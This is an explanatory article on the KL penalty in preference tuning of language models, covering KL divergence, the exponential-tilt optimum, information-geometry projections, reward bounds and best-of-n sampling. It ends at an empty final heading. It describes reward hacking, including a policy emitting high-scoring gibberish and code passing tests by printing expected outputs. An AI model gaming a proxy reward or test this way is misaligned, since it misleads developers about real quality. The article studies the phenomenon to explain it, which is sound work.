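# The KL Penalty in Preference Tuning: What Staying Close to a Reference Model Guarantees

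## What is the KL penalty, and why was it added to preference tuning?

The KL penalty is a term in the objective that developers use to tune a language model on human preferences. It penalises the model being trained, called the policy, for moving away from a fixed earlier model, called the reference model. The size of the penalty depends on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how one probability distribution differs from another. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes the penalty as the most common change practitioners make to the plain goal of maximising reward.

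KL divergence is an average over responses, so a policy with a small divergence from its reference model resembles it in a precise but narrow sense. The definition of the divergence, rather than the everyday meaning of "close", determines what a small value implies for rare, harmful or unfamiliar responses.

### Language models and preference tuning

Given a prompt and the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of its token probabilities:

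π(y | x) = π(y₁ | h₁) · π(y₂ | h₂) · … · π(yₙ | hₙ)

Here hₜ is the prompt and all tokens before position t, and the last token marks the end of the response. For each prompt, a language model therefore defines a probability distribution over complete responses. Preference tuning shifts probability towards the responses people like.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations of good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the resulting supervised model served as the reference. Labelers then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Finally, they sampled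 responses to another 31,000 prompts, scored them with the reward model, and used a reinforcement learning algorithm to make high-scoring responses more probable.

A reward model turns comparisons into scores through the Bradley-Terry model of paired choices. If r(x, y) is the score of response y, the probability that a person prefers y to another response y′ is

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]))

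Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves all the predictions unchanged, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out. A high score therefore means that a response is better than the alternatives, but doesn't show whether it is good in absolute terms.

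The score that training raises is a proxy reward. It stands in for the true reward, which is the quality the score is meant to measure. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the true reward was how faithfully a summary conveyed a Reddit post to someone who would read only the summary, and the proxy was the output of a network trained on human comparisons. Training on the proxy worked well. People preferred the summaries of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

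Labels can also cause the proxy reward to differ from the true reward. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a summariser that copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labelers preferred its output to human-written summaries in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news. The researchers concluded that the labelers had not judged the quality the model was meant to learn, because copying is quick to check and usually keeps a summary accurate.

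Some training now uses verifiable rewards instead of a learned reward model. An automatic check assigns these rewards, such as 1 point if the final answer to a math problem matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. Lambert lists reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards as the newest of three kinds of tuning, alongside supervised and preference tuning.

### KL divergence and its direction

For a policy π and a reference model π₀, the KL divergence is the average log ratio of their probabilities over samples from the policy:

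KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], summed over all responses y

The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is zero when their distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. At one nat, responses sampled from the policy are about 2.7 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, using the geometric mean of the ratio. At ten nats, they are about 22,000 times as probable.

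Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and tuning has moved half of the policy's probability onto a flattering answer that the reference model rarely gives.

| Response | Reference | Policy | Log ratio, policy to reference | Contribution to KL(policy ‖ reference) | Contribution to KL(reference ‖ policy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.70 | 0.25 | −1.030 | −0.257 | 0.721 |
| Hedged | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
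| Flattering | 0.05 | 0.50 | 2.303 | 1.151 | −0.115 |
| Total | | | | 0.894 nats | 0.606 nats |

The two totals differ because they average over different samples. Reverse KL, KL(policy ‖ reference), is the usual penalty and averages over the policy's responses. The policy now flatters half the time, so the new flattery contributes most to this total. Forward KL, KL(reference ‖ policy), averages over the reference model's responses, so the drop in plain answers contributes most.

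A policy that never flattered, and kept the other two answers in their old proportions, would have a reverse KL of only 0.05 nats but an infinite forward KL. Reverse KL is infinite when the policy gives some probability to a response that the reference model rules out. Zhao observes that this seldom happens in neural language models, which usually give every token some probability, although the probability of a long response can be extremely small. Practitioners often say "KL distance", although Lambert notes that the divergence does not meet the formal requirements for a distance.

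### The penalised objective and its budget form

Preference tuning with the penalty maximises

J(π) = average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

with both terms averaged over prompts. The penalty coefficient β is the price, in units of reward, of one nat. Take the three responses again and let the proxy reward be 1 for flattery and 0 for anything else. The shift in the table raises the average reward from 0.05 to 0.50 at a cost of 0.894 nats, so it beats staying at the reference model only if β is below about 0.50. Some other policy may do better still at a given β; the exact optimum reweights the reference distribution by exp(reward/β).

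In training, the penalty is subtracted from the reward for each sampled response, giving a score of r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]. The average of this score is the objective above. The value of β alone is little guide to how tightly the penalty constrains the policy, because that also depends on how the two terms are weighted and on the scale of the reward. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) multiplies the reward by 1 − β and the divergence by β, so each nat of divergence is weighted β/(1 − β) relative to a unit of reward. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward to a variance of 1 on the reference model's samples and set β to 0.03 for Reddit summaries, so ten nats of divergence lowered the score by 0.3 standard deviations of reward.

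The problem can also be stated as maximising the average reward subject to a hard limit, KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ K, where K is the KL budget. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, showed that the solution has the same reweighted form, with the budget determining how strong the reweighting is. Each budget that limits the policy thus corresponds to some β. In the penalised form, the developer chooses β, which determines how far the policy moves from π₀. In the budget form, the developer chooses the maximum distance, which determines β. Theoretical work still uses the budget form. For example, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses a budget that grows in proportion to the length of the response.

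### From whole responses to tokens

Scaling the budget with length makes sense because the KL divergence between two language models adds up over tokens. Both models build a response as a product of token probabilities, so the log ratio of the whole is a sum:

log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] = Σₜ log[π(yₜ | hₜ) / π₀(yₜ | hₜ)]

Now average over the policy's responses. For any given history hₜ, averaging the term for position t over the policy's next token gives exactly the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. This yields the chain rule:

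KL(π ‖ π₀) = average, over responses from π, of Σₜ KL(π(· | hₜ) ‖ π₀(· | hₜ))

The identity is useful in practice because a sum over the vocabulary at a single position is finite, while no one can sum over the infinitely many possible responses. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) used this to build a more stable estimator in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*.

The histories in the formula come from the policy, so a disagreement between the models is weighted by how often the policy reaches the point where they disagree. A few tokens can also account for most of the sum. Suppose the reference model opens its replies with "Yes" 90% of the time and "No" 10% of the time, while the policy uses each half the time. If the two models assign the same probabilities to every later token, the whole divergence of 0.51 nats comes from the first token, however long the reply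 is.

### Origin

The KL penalty comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while staying near a prior policy. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to models that generate sequences. They trained a recurrent neural network on melodies and froze a copy. They then tuned a second network with a reward for obeying rules of music theory, minus a penalty for its KL divergence from the frozen copy. Nobody could write a complete reward for a beautiful melody, so the rules corrected particular faults, such as a note repeated too often, and the frozen network supplied the rest. Listeners found the tuned network's melodies more pleasing than the original's. The method also raised the share of valid molecules in a chemistry task.

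Ziegler and colleagues replaced the handwritten rules with a reward model trained on human comparisons, and the recurrent network with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare, so they let β vary in some experiments. At each step a controller compared the measured KL with a target and raised or lowered β by at most 2%, which made the penalty behave much like a soft budget. For continuations of 24 tokens, the targets were 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 nats for cheerful text, or roughly 0.25 and 0.4 nats per token.

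### What the term is for

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty, and later papers have largely kept to them.

One purpose of the KL penalty is to keep text coherent. In the style experiments, labelers judged only the style of a passage, and the researchers relied on the KL term to keep it readable and on topic. They also tried training without the term, using an automatic sentiment classifier as the reward. In the samples they printed, the policy continued three unrelated story openings with the same string: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated such output 99.97% positive. This is reward hacking, which means raising the proxy reward while the true reward stays the same or falls.

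An accident in the same project showed that a model can write coherently and still behave badly. A bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training pursued the worst-rated text while still keeping the policy close to natural language. Labelers had instructions to give sexually explicit passages very low ratings, and the policy soon produced nothing else, in fluent prose, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

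The penalty also keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate. A reward model learns from comparisons between samples of particular models, and its scores become less reliable as the policy's responses become less like those samples. This is the only reason the InstructGPT paper gives for its penalty. Another remedy is to collect new labels during training. Ziegler and colleagues collected comparisons on the policy's latest output throughout training, which helped with summaries but made no clear difference to the style tasks. It also complicated their software and made label quality harder to control. A penalty is much cheaper, but it doesn't correct any errors in the original labels.

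The remaining purpose is variety. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that if one response has the highest reward, a policy that maximises reward alone will give that response every time. This holds even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The penalty works against such collapse because reverse KL splits into two parts:

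KL(π ‖ π₀) = average surprisal − entropy of π

Surprisal is the negative log probability that the reference model assigns to a response, and entropy measures how spread out the policy's responses are. The policy in the table has an average surprisal of 1.93 nats and an entropy of 1.04 nats. Subtracting the penalty therefore favors a wider spread of responses and discourages those to which the reference model assigns low probability.

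When Ziegler and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, the samples varied but were still gibberish. Coherence depends on the surprisal part of the penalty, and therefore on the reference model.

Not all of these reasons apply to verifiable rewards. When an automatic check replaces the learned reward model, there are no human comparisons for the policy to stray from, so the penalty is useful mainly for keeping outputs coherent and varied. The check may still be a proxy, however. For example, a program can pass a fixed set of code tests by printing the expected outputs without solving the problem.

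## In what sense is the tuned model a projection?

In ordinary geometry, projecting a point onto a plane means finding the nearest point of the plane. Information geometry treats probability distributions as points and uses KL divergence in place of squared distance. Preference tuning with a KL penalty involves two projections of this kind. The reward and β determine an ideal target distribution, which is a projection of the reference model. Training then moves the network towards a projection of that target, the closest distribution the network can represent.

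### Deriving the exact optimum

Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. The target is the exponential tilt, which multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results:

πᵦ(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The constant Z, known as the partition function, makes the probabilities sum to 1. Ziegler and colleagues mentioned in 2019 that this distribution is the optimum but gave no derivation. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, supplied a proof that needs only algebra. Take the logarithm of the definition and solve for the reward:

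r(y) = β · log[πᵦ(y) / π₀(y)] + β · log Z

For any distribution q over responses, the penalised objective J(q) is the average, over samples from q, of r(y) − β · log[q(y) / π₀(y)]. Substitute the expression for r(y). The terms in log π₀(y) cancel, which leaves

J(q) = β · log Z − β · KL(q ‖ πᵦ)

The first term doesn't depend on q. The second is zero when q is the tilt and negative for every other distribution. The tilt is therefore the unique optimum, and β · log Z is the highest score any policy can reach.

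Because the identity holds for every q, we can also use it to rank policies that fall short of the optimum. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) states the result in terms of regret: a policy's shortfall from the best possible score equals β times its KL divergence from the tilt. In the earlier example of plain, hedged and flattering answers, only flattery earns a reward. With β at 0.5, the tilt gives these answers 53%, 19% and 28% of the time and scores 0.139. The policy that flattered half the time and split the rest evenly scores 0.053. Its divergence from the tilt is 0.171 nats, and multiplying that by β gives the 0.086 gap between the two scores.

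The identity still applies when a network can't produce every possible distribution, which is usually the case. As *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) explains, the policy with the highest penalised reward in any class is the one closest to the tilt in reverse KL. This divergence differs from the penalty, which measures divergence from the reference model. In a successful run that starts at the reference model, divergence from the tilt falls while divergence from the reference model rises.

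In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) traces the exponential form of the optimum to work on control by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and to Ziebart's 2010 work on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Researchers who fine-tuned language models later largely rediscovered it.

### Two projections that are easy to confuse

The tilt comes from an I-projection. *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems* (Csiszar, 1975) defines the I-projection of a distribution R onto a convex set of distributions as the member Q of the set that minimizes KL(Q ‖ R). A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members.

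For tuning, R is the reference model, and the set contains all distributions with some given mean reward μ. Dymetman calls this set a moment slice. The slice is convex because mixing two distributions with mean reward μ gives another with the same mean. If μ lies strictly between the lowest and highest possible rewards, exactly one tilt lies on the slice, and it is the I-projection of the reference model. This tilt has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model of any distribution with mean reward μ.

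The other projection maps the tilt onto the policy class, the set of distributions the network can represent. Swamy's lecture notes, *The Information Geometry of RLHF* (2025), use "projection" in this sense. They describe fitting the reward model as a forward-KL projection of the preference data onto the available reward models, and reinforcement learning as a reverse-KL projection of the tilt onto the policy class.

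| | Reference model to tilt | Tilt to policy class |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Reference model | Tilt |
| Set | All distributions with mean reward μ | Distributions the network can represent |
| Quantity minimised | KL(q ‖ reference) | KL(q ‖ tilt) |
| Is the set convex? | Yes | Not in general |

A policy class may not be convex. Suppose a model writes three tokens, and its choice of each token can depend only on the one before. It can write 0 2 0 every time or 1 2 1 every time, but it can't write each half the time, because its choice after the 2 can't depend on the first token. When a class is not convex, the member closest to the tilt may not be unique, and Csiszar's theorems about I-projections no longer apply.

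The terminology is also confusing, because a reverse-KL projection is different from a *reverse I-projection*. Swamy's reverse-KL projection puts the distribution being chosen first in the divergence, as an I-projection does. A reverse I-projection, in Dymetman's terminology, puts it second, which makes it a forward-KL projection. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) explains that supervised fine-tuning is a projection of this second kind, because maximising the likelihood of example responses minimises the forward KL from their distribution to the model.

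### The Pythagorean identity

Let q be any distribution with mean reward μ, and let πᵦ be the tilt with the same mean. If the divergences are finite, then

KL(q ‖ π₀) = KL(q ‖ πᵦ) + KL(πᵦ ‖ π₀)

This follows from subtracting KL(q ‖ πᵦ) from KL(q ‖ π₀). The difference is the average over q of log[πᵦ(y) / π₀(y)], which equals μ/β − log Z. It depends on q only through the mean reward, so it is the same for every distribution on the slice. When q is the tilt πᵦ, KL(q ‖ πᵦ) is zero, so the shared value is KL(πᵦ ‖ π₀).

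The identity resembles Pythagoras's theorem, with KL divergences as the squared sides and the right angle at the tilt. It divides any policy's KL into the minimum needed to reach its mean reward and an excess that adds no reward. The policy that flatters half the time is 0.894 nats from the reference model. A tilt that flatters equally often keeps plain and hedged answers in their original proportions, at 37% and 13%, and is 0.830 nats away. The other 0.064 nats come from making plain and hedged answers equally common, though both receive the same reward. That change may still be worthwhile for reasons the reward doesn't measure.

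Csiszar proved the weaker result that, for convex sets in general, the left side is at least as large as the right. This covers the set of distributions with a mean reward of μ *or more*. If the reference model's mean reward is below μ, its projection onto this larger set is the same tilt, so any policy with a mean reward above μ must have a larger KL than the tilt. A policy can still have a large KL and very little reward, since nothing limits how far its KL exceeds the minimum for its reward.

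The geometry also shows why a KL budget leads to the same tilt as a penalty. The set of distributions within a given budget touches the slice with the highest reachable expected reward at a single point, which is the tilt. If the budget grows slightly, the highest attainable expected reward rises by β per extra nat.

### The path away from the reference model

Write λ for 1/β. As λ grows from zero, the tilt traces a path that starts at the reference model. The path is a one-parameter exponential family, meaning a set of distributions obtained by multiplying a base distribution by exp(λ · r(y)) and normalising. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) derives how the main quantities change along it (in that paper, β stands for what is λ here):

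- The derivative of log Z is the mean reward.
- The derivative of the mean reward is the variance of the reward.
- The derivative of the KL from the reference model is λ times that variance.

All means and variances are computed under the current tilt. Mean reward rises quickly while the tilted model still produces both high-scoring and low-scoring responses, and levels off once nearly all its responses have the same score. Near the reference model, the gain in reward grows with the square root of the KL, which follows from the rates at which mean reward and KL change.

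The variance of the reward is also the Fisher information of λ. Fisher information measures how sharply a distribution changes as its parameter changes, and it equals the variance of the derivative of the log probability. For the tilt, the derivative of log πᵦ(y) with respect to λ is r(y) minus the mean reward, so the two variances are equal. If λ increases by a small amount δ, the KL between the new tilt and the old one is about ½δ² times the variance.

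According to *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025), the mean of any other property of the responses changes along the path at a rate equal to that property's covariance with the score. If longer responses tend to score higher among the current tilt's samples, average length goes up, whether or not length is the reason for the higher scores. Average true reward likewise rises only while true reward has a positive covariance with the proxy reward among the current tilt's responses. A positive covariance among the reference model's responses doesn't guarantee this.

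Csiszar warns that, unlike in Euclidean geometry, points on the straight line between a distribution and its I-projection need not share that projection. Here, points on the line are mixtures, obtained by sampling sometimes from the reference model and sometimes from the tilt. Points on the exponential path do share the projection, since tilting an already tilted distribution by the same reward only increases λ.

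### Rewards of 0 and 1

The formulas become simple when a checker gives 1 to an accepted response and 0 to any other, as with many verifiable rewards. Let a be the reference model's acceptance rate. Dymetman gives the tilt's acceptance rate μ, the λ needed to reach a chosen rate, and the KL cost:

μ = a · exp(λ) / (1 − a + a · exp(λ))

λ = 1/β = log[μ / (1 − μ)] − log[a / (1 − a)]

KL(πᵦ ‖ π₀) = μ · log(μ/a) + (1 − μ) · log[(1 − μ) / (1 − a)]

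The formula for λ is a difference in log odds. Tilting multiplies the odds of acceptance by exp(1/β), whatever the starting odds. To go from a 10% acceptance rate to 90%, the odds must rise from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81, so 1/β is log 81, or about 4.4. The tuned model's KL divergence from the reference model is then 1.76 nats.

| Acceptance rate of the tilt | 1/β | β | KL from a reference model with a 10% rate |
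|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | no finite value | 0 nats |
| 50% | 2.20 | 0.46 | 0.51 nats |
| 90% | 4.39 | 0.23 | 1.76 nats |
| 99% | 6.79 | 0.15 | 2.22 nats |
| 100%, in the limit | unbounded | 0 | 2.30 nats |

As β shrinks, the acceptance rate approaches 100%, but the tilted model's KL divergence from the reference never exceeds −log a, which here is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. The divergence stays bounded even as the penalty almost vanishes, because the checker's reward depends only on whether a response is accepted. Tuning therefore raises the share of accepted responses without changing the relative probabilities among them.

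The same β can have quite different effects on different reference models. Dymetman compares the β needed to reach a 90% acceptance rate from several starting rates. A model that begins at 10% needs a β of about 0.23, one that begins at 50% needs 0.45, and one that begins at 90% needs no tilt. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues had earlier described β as lacking a clear meaning. Dymetman recommends choosing a target acceptance rate and setting β to match. This requires estimating a, which a developer can do by running the checker on a batch of the reference model's responses.

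### The filtered model

As β approaches zero, the tilt approaches the filtered model, which is the reference model conditioned on acceptance. The filtered model gives rejected responses probability zero and each accepted response y probability π₀(y)/a. If the reference model gives one correct proof twice as often as another, so does the filtered model. One can sample from the filtered model by drawing responses from the reference model until the checker accepts one.

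Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, take the filtered model as the ideal target for training on verifiable rewards. Of all the distributions that always give accepted responses, it is the closest to the reference model in reverse KL. For any such distribution q, the Pythagorean identity becomes

KL(q ‖ π₀) = KL(q ‖ filtered model) + log(1/a)

If a policy always passes the checker and its KL exceeds −log a, training has done more than filter the reference model, and the excess is exactly the policy's divergence from the filtered model. In an example from Dymetman, three of five possible responses are acceptable, and the reference model gives an acceptable one half the time. The filtered model has a KL of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the reference model. A policy that always gives one particular acceptable answer, to which the reference model assigns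 a probability of 10%, has a KL of 2.30 nats. Both receive the maximum reward, and the second policy's extra 1.61 nats come from dropping the other two acceptable answers.

With β at 0.1, the filtered model scores 0.93 on the penalised objective and the single-answer policy scores 0.77. The gap is 1.61β, so it shrinks with β. At β = 0 the two tie with each other and with every other distribution over accepted responses. As β approaches zero, the optimum therefore approaches the filtered model, but with no penalty at all, the details of training determine which of the tied distributions the model learns.

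The convergence also depends on the direction of the divergence. The forward KL from the filtered model to the tilt is −log μ, which is 0.105 nats at 90% acceptance and goes to zero as μ approaches 1. The reverse KL, from the tilt to the filtered model, is infinite for every positive β, because the tilt, like nearly all neural language models, gives rejected responses some probability. Developers therefore can't use the reverse KL to the filtered model as a training loss, even for a policy close to that model. Kruszewski and colleagues instead train toward the filtered model with other divergences, which stay finite.

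### The Bayesian reading

The formula for the tilt has the form of Bayes' rule. In their paper on Bayesian inference, Korbak and colleagues treat the reference model as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence, and the tilt as the posterior. When the reward comes from a checker and β is near zero, this amounts to conditioning the reference model's distribution on the checker accepting the response.

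Suppose an inspector passes every good response from the reference model and passes each bad one with probability exp(−1/β). The tilted distribution is exactly the distribution of responses that pass. With a larger β, more bad responses pass, so passing is weaker evidence that a response is good. At the β that takes acceptance from 10% to 90%, a bad response passes with probability 1/81, so the chance that a passed response is good is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/81), which is 90%.

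The Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough scale for the evidence from a learned reward model. If the scores are left in their original units, exp(r(y) − r(y′)) is the odds that a person prefers y to y′. At β = 1, tilting multiplies the relative probability of the two responses by these odds. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is the odds to the tenth power, as though ten people had independently made the same choice. If y scores one point higher than y′, 73% of people prefer it, but the multiplier at β = 0.1 is about 22,000. With a small β, a modest preference can therefore count as overwhelming evidence, and errors in the reward model are amplified in the same way.

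In this reading, log Z is the log probability of the evidence, and J(q)/β is a lower bound on it, with a gap of KL(q ‖ πᵦ). Raising such a bound is called variational inference, so KL-penalised training is variational inference with the network as the approximating distribution.

Korbak and colleagues see the main benefit as separating two problems. The developer first defines a target distribution, then finds a way to approximate it or sample from it, such as tuning the model or filtering its responses at the time of use. A bad result may come from a wrong target, for instance because the reward model was poor, or from a poor approximation of a good target, and more training can fix only the poor approximation.

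They go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for tuning language models. They say that maximising reward without a divergence penalty leads to degenerate text, whereas tuning works well with methods that minimise a divergence but aren't equivalent to reinforcement learning. The evidence that the penalty is needed has since become less clear-cut, because some developers now train on verifiable rewards with β set to zero, as Kruszewski and colleagues note. Algebra can't settle the dispute, since both descriptions give the same objective and the same optimum.

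The reward is "evidence" only in a loose sense. Fan calls exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood because it need not come from a model of how data arise. The developer chooses β, which sets how much to trust the reward. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on that choice.

### What the picture assumes

The tilt is the optimum over all distributions, and a network may be unable to represent it. The difficulty is clearest in the filtered model's token probabilities. After a history hₜ, the filtered model gives the next token a probability of

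π₀(yₜ | hₜ) · P(accepted | hₜ, yₜ) / P(accepted | hₜ)

where both acceptance probabilities refer to the reference model's own continuations. To match this on a math problem, the network would have to know at the first word how likely the reference model was, from each possible start, to reach the right answer. Dymetman cites results showing that for some simple checkers no standard autoregressive model can match the filtered model. When the target is out of reach, a small β can favor a policy that repeats a few accepted answers.

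The training loss then also matters. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, compares maximising the penalised reward with a regression that fits the log ratios between the policy and the distribution that generated the data. Both methods target the same tilt and reach it if the network can represent it. Otherwise they can end at different policies, because maximising the penalised reward minimises reverse KL, while the regression minimises a squared log ratio. Zhang also shows that tilting each token separately, by how much it improves the expected reward, does not generally give the tilt of the whole response.

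Even when the network can represent the target, the derivation only identifies the optimum and doesn't show that training reaches it. Training takes a finite number of noisy steps from the reference model, and Dymetman points out that gradient methods are not guaranteed to reach the global optimum. Fan adds that many practical algorithms optimise surrogates for the penalised objective. So a policy partway through training need not lie on the exponential path, and its KL may be well above the minimum needed for its reward.

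Finally, the derivation is for a single fixed prompt, but in practice one network answers all prompts, so a change that helps with one can alter its answers to others. Z also differs from prompt to prompt, although adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves its tilt unchanged. The same β can have very different effects across prompts. If β multiplies the odds of acceptance by 81, the acceptance rate rises from 50% to 98.8% on one prompt, from 1% to 45% on another, and from 0.1% to 7.5% on a third. At the exact optimum, the KL divergences from the reference model on these prompts are 0.63, 1.39 and 0.25 nats. An average KL over many prompts can therefore hide large differences in how far the policy has moved on each.

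## How much reward does a KL budget buy, and when does true quality fall?

Near the reference model, the gain in reward from tilting grows with the square root of the KL. If the reference model's rewards follow a bell curve, this rule holds at any distance, so doubling the gain takes four times the KL. The rule applies to the reward used in training. When that reward is a proxy, true quality often rises with it for a while and then falls.

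### The square-root law

Suppose the rewards of the reference model's responses to a prompt follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The tilt multiplies the density at each reward r by exp(r/β). Completing the square gives

exp(−(r − μ)²/2σ²) · exp(r/β) ∝ exp(−(r − μ − σ²/β)²/2σ²)

The tilted rewards are Gaussian again, with the same spread and a mean that is higher by σ²/β. Since responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, the tilt's KL from the reference model equals the KL between the two reward distributions. For two Gaussians with the same spread, that is the squared shift divided by 2σ²:

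gain = σ²/β and K = σ²/(2β²)

Eliminating β leaves the square-root law:

gain = σ√(2K)

A budget of 2 nats therefore allows a reward gain of 2σ, and 8 nats allow 4σ. About one in 44 of the reference model's responses scores at least 2σ above the mean, and about one in 32,000 scores at least 4σ above it. The first 1σ of gain takes half a nat, while going from 3σ to 4σ takes 3.5 nats.

Under these formulas, halving β doubles the gain and quadruples the KL. At the β of 0.03 that Ziegler and colleagues used for Reddit summaries, exactly Gaussian rewards with a variance of 1 would put the optimum 33 standard deviations above the mean and 556 nats from the reference model. There is no reason to expect scores to stay Gaussian that far out, so the law is a guide only for moderate budgets.

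### A ceiling for every policy

The square-root law gives the gain of one particular policy, the tilt. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, showed that the same expression is an upper limit for every policy, provided the reward has light tails. The proof uses the Donsker-Varadhan inequality, which holds for any policy π and any function f of the response:

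average of f under π ≤ KL(π ‖ π₀) + log[average of exp(f) under π₀]

This is the earlier result that no policy scores above β · log Z on the penalised objective, with f in place of r/β. Now let f be t · (r − μ) for some positive number t, and divide by t:

gain ≤ K/t + (1/t) · log[average of exp(t(r − μ)) under π₀]

A reward is sub-Gaussian if the logarithm on the right is at most t²σ²/2 for every t, which roughly means that extreme rewards are no more common than under a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The gain is then at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

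The argument applies to any policy, however it was produced, so, as Mroueh stresses, a better training algorithm can't exceed the limit. Only a reference model with a wider spread of rewards, or heavier tails, can raise it. With slightly heavier tails, the limit gains a term proportional to K. With much heavier tails, the limit can disappear, which makes room for reward hacking.

A reward between 0 and 1 is always sub-Gaussian with σ of at most one half, so its average can change by no more than √(K/2). In the earlier checker example, raising acceptance from 10% to 90% requires a KL divergence of 1.76 nats. The actual gain is 0.80, close to the limit of 0.94 for that divergence.

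The inequality applies to any score with light tails, including scores not used in training, and it limits losses as well as gains. If true reward is sub-Gaussian and a policy is within 2 nats of the reference model, the policy's average true reward can be at most 2σ below the reference model's. This is a weak guarantee, because with Gaussian rewards a response 2σ below the mean is worse than about 98% of the reference model's responses.

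### Best-of-n sampling

A developer can also raise reward without training by using best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. The selected responses follow a different distribution from the reference model's, so best-of-n is a policy with its own KL from the reference model.

To calculate this KL, rank the possible responses by reward on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). If there are no ties and each response has a negligible probability, the rank u of a single sample is uniform. The best of n samples ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density at u is n · uⁿ⁻¹. That is also the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, and averaging its logarithm gives the KL:

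∫ n · uⁿ⁻¹ · log(n · uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

At n = 16 the formula gives about 1.8 nats. With Gaussian rewards, best-of-n comes close to the most that any policy could gain at the same KL:

| n | KL from the formula | Average gain of best-of-n | Upper limit at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 nats | 0.56σ | 0.62σ |
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 1.03σ | 1.13σ |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 1.77σ | 1.92σ |
| 100 | 3.62 nats | 2.51σ | 2.69σ |
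| 1,000 | 5.91 nats | 3.24σ | 3.44σ |

For years researchers treated the formula for best-of-n's KL as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. In their simplest counterexample, a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse answer only if all n samples are the worse answer, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the policy approaches one that always gives the better answer, and its KL approaches but never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and grows without limit.

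The formula fails when the same response is likely to appear more than once among the samples. Beirami and colleagues showed that its error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. At n = 16, the error is below 0.05 nats if no response has a probability above 1 in 10,000. Long, open-ended answers usually meet such a condition, but short factual ones don't. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was well above a tighter bound from the same paper even when n was about 20. Published comparisons that rely on the formula therefore overstate how far best-of-n moves from the reference model and understate how much reward it gains per nat.

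Best-of-n is also convenient for experiments, because a single pool of samples from the reference model is enough to estimate the true reward for every n up to the size of the pool. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's Law* describes the estimator. Researchers score each sample with both the proxy and the true reward, then average the true reward of the top sample by proxy score across all subsets of size n. This average has a simple closed form because each sample's weight depends only on its rank under the proxy.

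### The rise and fall of gold reward

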